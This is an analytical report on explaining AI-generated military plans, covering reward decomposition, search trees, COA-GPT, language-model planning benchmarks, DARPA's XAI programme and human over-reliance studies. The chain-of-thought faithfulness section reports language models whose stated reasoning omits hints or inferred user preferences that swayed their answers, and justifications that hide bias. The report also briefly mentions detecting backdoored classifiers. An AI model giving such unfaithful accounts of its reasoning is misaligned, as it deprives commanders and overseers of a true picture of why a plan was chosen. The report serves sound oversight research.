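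Some of the planner's omissions are not reflected in any number in its model. Firing the missile might reveal the ship's position, the strike might use up the only jammer before a more important attack tomorrow, or an ally might have a better weapon nearby. None of these changes the probability of destroying this target with these units, so break-even values would not reveal them. People who know the wider situation have to raise them, and a long list of checked assumptions might make them less likely to do so if it gives the impression that someone has already considered everything.

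Model reconciliation may also teach users the planner's mistakes. Its corrections always move the user's picture toward the planning model, so a user who accepts them also accepts any errors they contain. An officer who has accepted 0.9 for the drone may carry that figure into the next plan without questioning it. This is a real danger in the example, but the experiments so far can't show how common it would be, because their software always had the right facts. Experiments with deliberately poor recommendations come closer to testing it.

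The software should still offer corrections, because a commander with an outdated map needs them. The risk depends partly on how it presents them. "The drone has a 0.9 chance of a track" encourages the commander to give up their lower estimate. "The planning model uses 0.9 for the drone, from trials in clear weather, and the plan changes below 0.70" gives the same correction with the information the commander needs to reject it.

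## Can plans made by neural networks and language models be explained?

The methods described so far need a planning model that lists each action, what it requires and what it changes. Software answers "why not the satellite?" by adding a constraint to that model and planning again. A trained neural network contains no such list. It is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a description of the situation into an output. Training adjusts the weights together until the outputs score well. A network may have learned that the aircraft needs a jammer, but there is no single line an engineer can delete to remove that rule and see which plan would follow.

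Some planners are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the software receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward, which can be negative. Over thousands of attempts it learns which actions lead to the largest total reward. Many of these systems learn an expected score for each action, which Saulières defines as the total reward to expect from taking the action now and then continuing with the software's usual choices. The software takes the action with the highest expected score.

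### Splitting the expected score

If the aircraft scores 71 and the missile 67, a commander learns only which one the software ranks higher. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split such scores into parts that a person can understand.

1. The designers sort the rewards into types, such as enemy losses, friendly losses and time.
2. During training, the simulator reports the reward for each type separately.
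3. The software learns a separate expected score for each type.
4. It adds these scores together and takes the action with the highest total.
5. To explain a choice, it subtracts the alternative's score from the chosen action's score, type by type.

Suppose a network has to choose between the aircraft and the missile in the 40-minute example, and its expected scores (invented here) are as follows.

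| Part of the score | Aircraft | Missile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the target | 72 | 63 | +9 |
| Missiles left for later | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Friendly losses | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Time taken | −7 | −4 | −3 |
| Total | 71 | 67 | +4 |

The last column is a contrastive explanation. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such explanations to a "minimum sufficient explanation", the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The aircraft's disadvantages total 7. Its better chance of destroying the target is worth 9, which outweighs them, so the explanation can leave out the spare missile.

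*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game Gopher, in which the software moved left instead of moving left and firing. The part of the score that came from the gopher favored moving left without firing by 0.396, but the part from the ground counted against it by 0.047.

Splitting the score into parts gives a faithful explanation, because the parts add up to the number that determined the choice. It can also expose bad forecasts. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained software on a simple strategy game with six types of reward. The software often forecast heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, although it appeared never to attack a friendly unit when it had another choice. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced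 it to a training method that learns while the software is still trying random actions. Eight of the study's 124 participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the score split into parts.

But the parts don't show where a forecast comes from. The 0.72 in the planning model is 0.9 × 0.8, and an officer can dispute either number, while the −4 for friendly losses is simply the network's output. Anderson and colleagues also made small changes to the situation, such as removing a tank or turning a friendly unit into an enemy one, and showed how much each part changed. This shows what the forecast depends on, but not whether it is right.

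The method also works only for the next action. The expected score for sending the satellite assumes that the network makes every later choice, so a commander cannot use it to assess sending the satellite and then the missile. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system in which a language model takes the user's question and separate tools calculate the answer, also splits the score by time to show when the network predicts each reward will come. This gives a commander some idea of what the network predicts will happen next, but only as a series of numbers.

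### Showing the futures the software considered

Other systems look ahead before choosing, as chess programs do, and can display the possibilities they evaluated. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, built one for a two-player game with a decision every 30 seconds. Each side buys buildings that produce troops, which march along two lanes to attack the other side's bases.

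The software has two trained networks. One predicts the situation 30 seconds later. The other estimates the chance of winning after each possible action, and the software uses it to rank actions and to judge situations. At each decision, the software combines its 20 highest-ranked actions with the enemy's 10 highest-ranked replies, which gives 200 predicted situations. From each of these it looks ahead again with 5 actions and 3 replies, which gives 3,000 situations one minute ahead. It estimates the chance of winning in each, then takes the action that leaves it best off if the enemy always chooses the reply that is worst for the software.

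This branching set of futures is called a search tree. The display starts with the path the software expects both sides to follow, and the user can open other branches to compare them. A user who can't judge the whole strategy may still be able to judge a single step.

Three of the system's developers and two of its designers spent about four hours looking for errors in it. They chose 13 games the software had lost and focused on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply. In one branch, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the enemy had troops but no building that could produce them. A third continued past a point where the software had already lost, and still gave it some chance of winning. The team then wrote a short program to check six lost games for rising base health and found it in four.

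These errors resemble the broken preconditions that a plan checker checks for, and someone who knows the rules can find them without being a better strategist than the software. But the five people had built the system and knew which games it had lost. A commander reviewing a plan has neither advantage, and 3,000 futures are too many to inspect.

The tree also contains only the actions that the software ranked highly. The game sometimes allows tens of thousands of actions, and the software examines 20, so the commander's preferred option may be missing. The display depends on a description of the battlefield that people can read, in this case the number of troops of each type in each part of a lane. Some systems instead look ahead using an internal code learned in training, and Lam and colleagues expect trees to become harder to show to people as software moves in that direction.

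### COA-GPT

Language models seem to avoid this problem because they can write a plan and the reasons for it in ordinary English. The best-documented military example is the US Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). It gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 Turbo the mission, a description of the terrain, a list of all friendly and enemy units with their positions, and short extracts from Army doctrine. Another version also received a map image.

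The model returns one or more courses of action (COAs). Each has a name, a short overview, and one command for every friendly unit. The command is either to move to a point on the map, fighting any enemies the unit meets, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The user can ask for changes in plain language, and the model writes a new version.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units. They gave the same two pieces of feedback each time, first to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and then to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split most of the other units between the two enemy artillery positions. For each version they generated five COAs and simulated each one ten times.

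Even without feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier software trained by reinforcement learning. Feedback raised the scores further, and the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert who steered the units throughout the game. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because its units followed a single command from start to finish. The feedback came from researchers who knew the scenario, so the gains show that the model could use good advice. The enemy mostly held fixed positions, which made the plans easier to get right.

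The Army has kept developing the system. It was part of a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Leaders can now show what they want by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap the system's components. The article gives no results on the quality of the plans.

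### How well do leading models plan?

Around 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo was released, several studies concluded that language models could not plan reliably. Newer models plan far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested language models on 360 new problems of the kind used in planning competitions. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best specialized planner, and still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. Some plans ran to hundreds of steps. The test accepted any plan that worked, however long.

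The plans are often longer than they need to be. In October 2026, *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling) tested models on sliding-tile puzzles, which they had to solve in one attempt without tools. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle, but found the shortest solution only 27, 24 and 10 percent of the time. On puzzles that needed 50 or 60 moves, GPT-6 Astra took about 71 more moves than necessary. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, every model scored lower on planning than on reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on both, with 50 percent on planning and 60 percent on reasoning.

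*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which military staff define the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the models, briefs included 58 percent of the required points when a single document stated them, but only 33 percent when the model had to infer them.

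About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. One brief listed the enemy government's weaknesses and called for publishing evidence of its killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken that government. A reader could agree with every sentence in such a brief and still miss the omission. The briefs also contained about four of the listed mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

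A language model did the grading, and it agreed with four trained planners about as well as they agreed with one another. The test had no human-written briefs for comparison, so it can't show whether a staff would do better under the same 3,000-word limit.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

COA-GPT's prompt requires the model to explain in the overview why the COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others, but not to assess whether it is. A bad plan would therefore also come with an argument in its favor. The required format puts the overview before the commands, so the model justifies the plan before it assigns any units.

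The reasons a language model gives are generated text, like the plan itself, and the method doesn't ensure that they match what led to the commands. If a commander asks "why not the satellite?", the model can write a fluent answer without working out any plan that uses the satellite.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an argument written afterwards, because the model uses it to produce the answer, but it can leave things out. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

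*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints added. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 40 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
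|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answer would have seen the hint in about a third of the cases. A commander is likely to read only the final answer, since a COA arrives as a finished product and the reasoning behind it can be very long.

Whether a model records what influenced its answer also depends on where the influence came from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models a clue about the user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a file or message that the model retrieved with a tool. When their answers followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to do so if the clue came through a tool, by 8 to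 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to record it when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it.

Planning software gets most of its information from databases and messages. Suppose one of the emails it retrieves suggests that the commander dislikes exposing ships. The model might reject the missile for that reason but justify choosing the aircraft by citing its higher chance of a hit. The justification would be true, but the commander would not learn that a guess about their preferences had affected the plan.

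*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. It found that models gave justifications that hid a consistent bias, though models that reason before answering did this less than others.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so counting mentions can make models look less faithful than they are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict what the first will do in similar cases. It did for every model tested, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So stated reasons are informative, but they are far from a full account. None of these studies used military plans, for which the rates may differ.

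A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the output changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a small computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of two of the program's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another model predict the results of such tests.

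For the aircraft plan, staff could generate the plan 30 times with the email about ships and 30 times without it. A single run each way would not be enough, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. If the missile appeared far more often without the email, the email had influenced the plan. Staff would still need to find out whether the plan was any good.

### Letting separate software check the plan

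The main answer to these problems is to have the language model propose plans and separate software test them. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes this approach, known as "LLM-Modulo", as treating language models as approximate sources of knowledge and using outside checkers to verify their proposals. If a plan fails, the checker returns the errors and the model tries again. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) uses such a loop for robots.

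A few lines of code could catch some mistakes. For example, the sample COA in COA-GPT's instructions gives an aviation unit a command that carries a mechanized infantry unit's identification number. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan in their test through an existing checking program and discarded those that failed.

In the 40-minute example, suppose a language model proposes the satellite, jammer and aircraft. The checker adds up the times and reports that the strike would come at minute 45, five minutes too late. The model then proposes the drone and missile, and this plan passes the check. A planner given the same problem finds the drone, jammer and aircraft, and reports that the model's plan works but is 0.09 worse. If the commander asks "why not the satellite?", the planner replans to produce an answer, as before.

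This explains how the missile plan compares with the alternatives, not why the language model proposed it. The comparison holds even if the model chose the missile for a bad reason, and it is usually more useful than the model's reason to a commander deciding whether to approve the plan.

The language model can also translate between the commander and the planner. In *SokoBench* (2026), a language model writes the problem in a standard planning language, one program checks that it is well formed, and a conventional planner solves it. This was much slower than having the model reason alone. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. The models translated between 92 and 96 percent of the goals correctly, and ambiguous wording caused some of the errors.

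Those rates are high for one question but less reassuring over a conversation. If they applied to a commander's questions and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistranslation in ten questions would be between 34 and 57 percent. The planner would then correctly answer a question the commander had not asked. This is another reason for the software to show how it interpreted each question.

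Translating a finished plan so that a checker can test it has the same weakness. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) used a language model to turn each plan into a formal description for a checking program, which returned "unknown" for some plans. According to the study, counting these results as valid can make the system look more reliable than it is. A commander's display should show them as "unknown", since a blank space would look like a pass.

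A simulator can check a plan when nobody has written a planning model. It can simulate both the recommended plan and the commander's alternative, then compare losses and time. This works for any plan, including one from a network trained by reinforcement learning. COA-GPT already simulates the approved COA and reports the results. But the results depend on the simulator's assumptions. A plan that beats an enemy who stays in fixed positions, as in COA-GPT's tests, may fail against one who moves to block the bridges.

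A checker also tests only the facts it has, so the drone plan still passes if the planning model omits cloud. A language model might help by reading a weather report that no one has entered into the planning model and suggesting that the drone's 0.9 be lowered. The results from MA-Bench suggest that the language model would often miss this, since the report would mention cloud but the model would have to infer its effect on the drone.

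## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program find?

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program produced two of the experiments described above, one on splitting a game-playing program's expected score into parts and one on displaying its search tree. DARPA drew up XAI in 2015, spent a year consulting researchers, and called for proposals in August 2016. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021.

The program aimed to create machine learning methods that let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Gunning was the program's first manager, and Aha led its evaluation. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, so an explanation that only made users more confident would not meet the goal.

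At the time, the most accurate methods, such as neural networks, seemed the hardest to explain. DARPA therefore paid some researchers to alter neural networks so that they would learn features a person could recognize, and others to build models with a readable structure, such as chains of cause and effect. Others left the model unchanged and tested it from outside to build a simpler approximation of it, as LIME does. Eleven teams developed these methods. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

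### Two problem areas

One half of the program dealt with data analysis. Software searches large amounts of video, images and text and makes recommendations, and an intelligence analyst decides which ones to report. The other half dealt with autonomy, where an operator sends autonomous systems on a series of missions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) describes software that learns how to act in simulated missions and explains its behavior in an after-action review, a discussion held after the mission. The operator then decides which future tasks to give it.

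Six teams worked on autonomy, three of them on data analysis as well. Gunning and Aha list their early test problems:

| Team | Autonomy test problems |
|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Driving; the strategy game StarCraft II |
| Charles River Analytics | Atari games; StarCraft II |
| UCLA | Robots doing everyday tasks in virtual reality; driving in a video game |
| Oregon State | Strategy games |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Simulated drone flights |
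| Carnegie Mellon | Standard training simulations; the electrical grid; service robots; educational software |

These problems are closer to planning than labeling a picture is, because they involve sequences of decisions. But the software typically chooses one action, observes the result, and chooses again. None of the teams had to assemble a finished plan from many units or ask a person to choose between such plans. The strategy games come closest, because the software decides which troops to buy, but in the Oregon State version it makes one purchase at a time and sees the enemy's response before the next.

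The program's list of questions that users should be able to answer is still useful for planning. It includes the contrastive question, "Why not something else?" It also includes "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?", which are not among the six questions that Fox and colleagues listed for planners.

### How the program measured explanations

Gunning and Aha write that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps. The psychology team described the process as a chain. An explanation changes the user's mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works. A better mental model should improve the user's work and lead to appropriate trust. Researchers tested each link separately:

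| Measure | What it tests | In the 40-minute example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether the user finds the explanation clear and useful | The commander says the reasons for the aircraft are clear |
| Mental model | Whether the user can predict what the system will do | The commander predicts a switch to the missile if the jammer arrives after minute 20 |
| Task performance | Whether the user does the job better | The commander approves better plans |
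| Appropriate trust | Whether the user knows when to rely on the system | The commander accepts the drone plan in clear weather and rejects it in low cloud |

Identifying and correcting the system's errors, which is closest to catching a flawed plan, counted only as "extra credit".

The evaluators asked teams to compare four conditions: the new system with full explanations, the new system with partial explanations, the new system with no explanations, and an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations shows what the explanations add, and comparing it with the ordinary system shows whether making a system explainable reduces its performance.

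Later work supports keeping the measures separate. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained software to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. They showed 100 people online a moment from a game with an explanation, and asked which goal the software was pursuing. Random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time.

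| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the software in a similar situation during training | 53% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 35% |
| Description of the next action in words | 29% |
| Highlights on the parts of the screen that most affected the next action | 23% |

The two explanations that went beyond the next action did better than the two that described only that action, though the forecast did so mainly because only one goal had negative rewards. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not track their accuracy. With the descriptions of the next action, more confident answers were less likely to be right. The participants were members of the public, but commanders face a similar task, since they need to know whether a plan pursues their intent. A commander who says that an explanation is clear may still have misunderstood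 the planner's goal.

A good mental model of the software is not enough either. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 slide deck by Turek, the manager who took over the program, describes a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs on medical images and explains its answer by showing similar examples. The participating radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could identify the condition. Similarly, a commander might learn to predict that the planner will choose the drone without knowing whether the drone will work today.

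### What the program concluded

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, many of them on online marketplaces for small paid tasks. Testing on this scale was unusual, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that researchers often do not test explanation methods on people.

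DARPA originally planned for the teams to solve common problems in the second phase, but instead let them keep a variety of problems. The variety covered more kinds of explanation, but the teams' results are hard to compare because their tasks, users and measures differed. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a system for scoring how well each team had designed its user studies.

Gunning's 2017 schedule also called for the psychology team to produce a computational model of explanation, meaning software based on psychological theories, after 24 months. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead, including the chain from explanation to trust. So the program left no way to calculate in advance whether an explanation will help a particular person. Anyone who builds explanations for commanders still has to test them on commanders, or on people as similar to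 them as possible.

The trade-off between accuracy and explainability was less strict than DARPA had assumed. Turek's example is a Berkeley method that checks whether an image classifier relies on the same kind of evidence it learned from in training. Using this check to revise the classifier's answers raised its accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 percent when telling similar aircraft apart.

Turek also lists lessons from the user studies. Users prefer systems that explain their decisions, but explanations improve their work only if the task is hard enough for them to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation can make users perform worse. Explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable in unusual cases. This last lesson is the most encouraging for someone checking plans, but Turek gives no figures for it.

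In one example, Carnegie Mellon researchers built a tool for finding image classifiers that someone had altered to give a wrong answer when a picture contains a hidden trigger. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. That person was looking for sabotage, unlike someone who receives a recommendation and has no particular reason to doubt it.

The program's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user. In the 40-minute example, an air battle manager might want the timing of each step, a commander what is lost by using the missile, and a developer the planner's whole search. Turek lists commanders among the program's intended users, separately from developers and regulators.

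Berkeley researchers also built a self-driving system that follows rules its user gives it in ordinary language. Turek reports that this improved safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. For a planner, the equivalent would be a commander adding the rule that low cloud cuts an optical drone's chance of a track. However, greater trust is not always appropriate. A commander who has taught the planner about cloud may also trust it more on fuel or enemy radars, which the rule doesn't cover.

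### Oregon State's search for a better explanation

The Oregon State studies matter most for planning because they dealt with strategy games and asked people to find faults in the software's reasoning. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarize the series in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*.

In the first study, 124 people without AI training watched software control a tank and choose which of four surrounding areas to attack. One group got no explanations. A second saw highlights on the parts of the screen that had influenced the choice, a third saw the expected score split into types of reward, and a fourth saw both. In a two-hour session, participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing it. At the end they wrote down how they thought the software worked.

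Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the software significantly better than the group with none. The split scores helped people predict its choices more than the highlights did, but results in every group varied widely from one decision to the next. The most effective explanations also required significantly more mental effort. No group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions, which suggests that an officer would need more than a few examples to learn when to expect a planner to go wrong.

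The researchers suspected that people struggle to form a coherent picture of software that, like the tank software, scores its possible actions without predicting what would follow. They therefore built the StarCraft player described earlier, which looks ahead before choosing an action.

Researchers then divided 22 students into two groups of 11. Both groups watched the same software make the same choices, but only one group could see its predictions. That group made 48 statements about the software's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the other made 20. Ten of the students who saw the predictions made at least one such statement, compared with five of those who did not. The result suggests that people can use predicted futures to think about a decision. It does not show that they judged the decisions correctly, and the count included remarks that an explanation was confusing.

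### After-Action Review for AI

While watching these participants, the researchers noticed that people had to work out how to examine the software as well as what was wrong with it. They borrowed a procedure from the US Army, which developed the after-action review in the 1970s. After a training exercise, a leader asks soldiers what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to do better. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted this for one person assessing software:

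1. A facilitator explains the situation and the rules.
2. The facilitator explains what the software is trying to achieve.
3. Before a decision, the reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches and describes what happened.
5. The reviewer works out why, with the help of the software's explanation.
6. The reviewer says what they would change, and may also say whether they would let the software make this decision for them.
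7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, the reviewer sums up what they have learned.

The third step keeps reviewers from accepting whatever the software does. Early trials used paper drawings and index cards, and participants said the procedure helped them organize their thoughts.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports the controlled experiment that followed. The 65 participants had each played strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken an AI class. Their median age was 24. Coin flips assigned 33 of them to use the structured review and 32 to work without it. Both groups saw the same explanations.

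After a 30- to 40-minute tutorial, participants watched a game replay that paused at two decisions. At each one, they predicted the software's choice, watched what it did, and then opened part of its search tree. They marked anything that looked wrong and described the problem, spending 10 to 40 minutes on each decision. People in the review group also had to write why the software had made its choice and what they would change. They went through the tree one row at a time and could label the problems they found. The other group could move around the tree as they liked.

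The tree contained ten known bugs based on errors the software had really made. Half were impossible predictions and half were wrong estimates of the chance of winning. In one case, the software estimated that it had more than a 99 percent chance of winning if it bought one marine and a 0.1 percent chance if it bought two.

| | Explanations only | Explanations and review |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32 | 33 |
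| Average number of problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 8% | 23% |
| Share of reports that identified a bug | 12% | 18% |

For each of the ten bugs, more people found it in the review group than in the other group. Khanna and colleagues describe the review group's members as almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but their figure of 5.9 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of finding a bug divided by the chance of missing it, and the ratio of the odds is larger here than the ratio of the chances. For example, if 30 percent of one group and 7 percent of another found a bug, the first group's odds would be 5.7 times as high, but its members would be only 4.3 times as likely to find it. Members of the review group found an average of 2.3 of the ten bugs, about three times the other group's average of 0.8.

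That is still a large gain, though it is unclear which part of the procedure produced it. The review group answered more questions, covered the tree more systematically, used labels, and spent significantly more time. People who used labels that named an idea, such as "bad prediction", tended to find more bugs than people who used labels like "problem2", but this may be because more careful participants chose better labels.

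The conditions also made the bugs easier to find than flaws in a real plan would be. The researchers told participants in advance that the software would lose and that their job was to find problems. They trimmed the tree to a part that contained the bugs, and exaggerated some bugs that people in trial runs had rarely noticed. Even so, the review group missed more than three quarters of the bugs.

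Both groups had explanations, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the review, not the effect of the explanations. It also included no bug-free decisions, so it could not show how often reviewers reject sound reasoning. Such rejections could be a serious problem, since 82 percent of the review group's reports did not identify a known bug.

The results persuaded DARPA to extend the team's funding for another year, according to Oregon State University.

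### Reviews by experts and with a chatbot

Even the five people who had built the software and searched its trees for errors needed a way to decide where to look. Lam and colleagues report that early decisions were unhelpful because the software rated nearly every action the same. The team looked for sharp falls in the software's estimated chance of winning, and for decisions where that estimate varied greatly between actions. The researchers warn that searching without a procedure is like looking for a needle in a haystack.

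The researchers' most useful step for planning may be writing a short program to search other games for rising base health. Most of the flaws could be described simply enough to search for this way, so a flaw that one person found could be checked for in every later decision.

A more recent tool, described in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025), is for people who have just built a house with an AI teammate in the video game Minecraft. It replays the game from both players' viewpoints and marks the moments when the teammate made a decision. The user can ask a language model, GPT-4, questions such as why the teammate kept chopping wood when there was already enough.

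GPT-4 gets a description of the mission and a log of events, but not the video. One version of the teammate follows fixed if-then rules, and the log records which rule was active at each event, so GPT-4 can cite the rule that determined an action. That explanation would be faithful if GPT-4 read the log correctly. The other version is run by a language model, so its recorded conversation with the player may not show what determined its choices.

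Gu and colleagues propose an experiment in which teams build a house three times, with or without the tool between rounds. The researchers could add errors to the teammate's perception, decisions or actions to see whether people can work out what went wrong. The researchers have not reported any results. Earlier systems that used language models to explain robots' logs gave clear but sometimes inaccurate explanations, so the experiment would also need to check GPT-4's answers.

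### Reviewing a plan before anyone carries it out

A commander approving a plan cannot yet review what happened, but most of the other steps still work. The commander can say what the plan should be before seeing the recommendation, ask why the recommendation differs, and say what they would change. The commander's initial answer would also give the software a foil for the drone plan, such as "satellite and missile".

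Reviewers in the Oregon State experiment could find bugs without knowing how the game ended, because they could see from the tree alone when predictions contradicted each other or broke a rule. Staff could look for similar errors in a plan, such as a jammer in two places at once, or a drone with a 0.9 chance of a track in one course of action and 0.6 in another under the same conditions. The low cloud in the earlier examples would not show up as an error like these, and the experiment did not test whether a structured review helps people notice something missing.

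The evidence better fits another use, reviewing the planner after exercises to decide when to rely on it. DARPA had a similar use in mind for the operator in its autonomy problem. Staff would have time to compare the planner's predictions with what happened, and the results would reflect any weather that the planner had ignored. Staff could then turn each kind of error into an automatic check, as Lam and colleagues did, and run it on every new plan before a commander sees it. These checks would catch only the kinds of error already found.

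## Do explanations help people notice that a recommended plan is flawed?

An explanation can persuade people to accept a good plan they would otherwise have rejected, or show them what is wrong with a bad one. If it persuaded people to accept every plan, they would be right about all the good plans but miss all the flawed ones. Researchers call accepting a wrong recommendation over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance.

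To find out whether explanations reduce over-reliance, an experiment has to include some wrong recommendations, withhold explanations from some participants, and count the two kinds of mistake separately. Most experiments described so far lack at least one of these. The study of After-Action Review for AI, for example, included bugs in the software's reasoning but gave everyone explanations. The closest experiments on planning come from airline flight planning and US Army research on convoys.

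### Airline pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning program:

1. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a weather map by clicking on navigation points, and the program calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
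2. The constraints version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain, and the program then found the shortest route within those limits.
3. The automatic version had both tools and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, using default limits of no turbulence and no rain.

The experiment tested when and how a computer should advise. The program gave no reason for a suggestion beyond the limits it had used, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about explanations. But all three versions displayed the time, fuel and distance for up to four routes, so the pilots could compare a suggestion with their own alternative, much as users of contrastive planners do.

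Each pilot worked through four cases. The researchers chose the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the program would give poor advice on it. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, and the program treated the weather forecast as certain. Under its default limits it found an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, so the two could have merged. A western route was better, and the program would suggest it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

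| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 |

The NASA report *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* states that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. The counts were four of ten pilots with that design and one of ten with the other. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

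The records of the pilots thinking aloud as they worked are more informative than the totals. The pilots with the automatic version still considered alternatives. Nine of the ten worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. Several of them generated the western route, noticed moderate turbulence in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route without considering that the storms on either side of it might not follow the forecast. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

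Comparing alternatives doesn't help if the comparison leaves out the doubtful assumption, as the pilots' display did. A commander who compared the drone and satellite plans without questioning the drone's 0.9 chance of a track would make the same mistake.

The first case suggests why drawing a route made a difference. All 30 pilots went north around a storm, and 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the program took the one it suggested, which ran fairly close to the storm's forecast position. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six flew farther from the storm. The sketching pilots had to choose the route one leg at a time. Near the storm they zoomed in, saw how close the shorter leg came to it, and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and decided that it was fine. All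 the routes were reasonable, so the difference did no harm. Layton and colleagues, who designed the case, had not predicted the effect.

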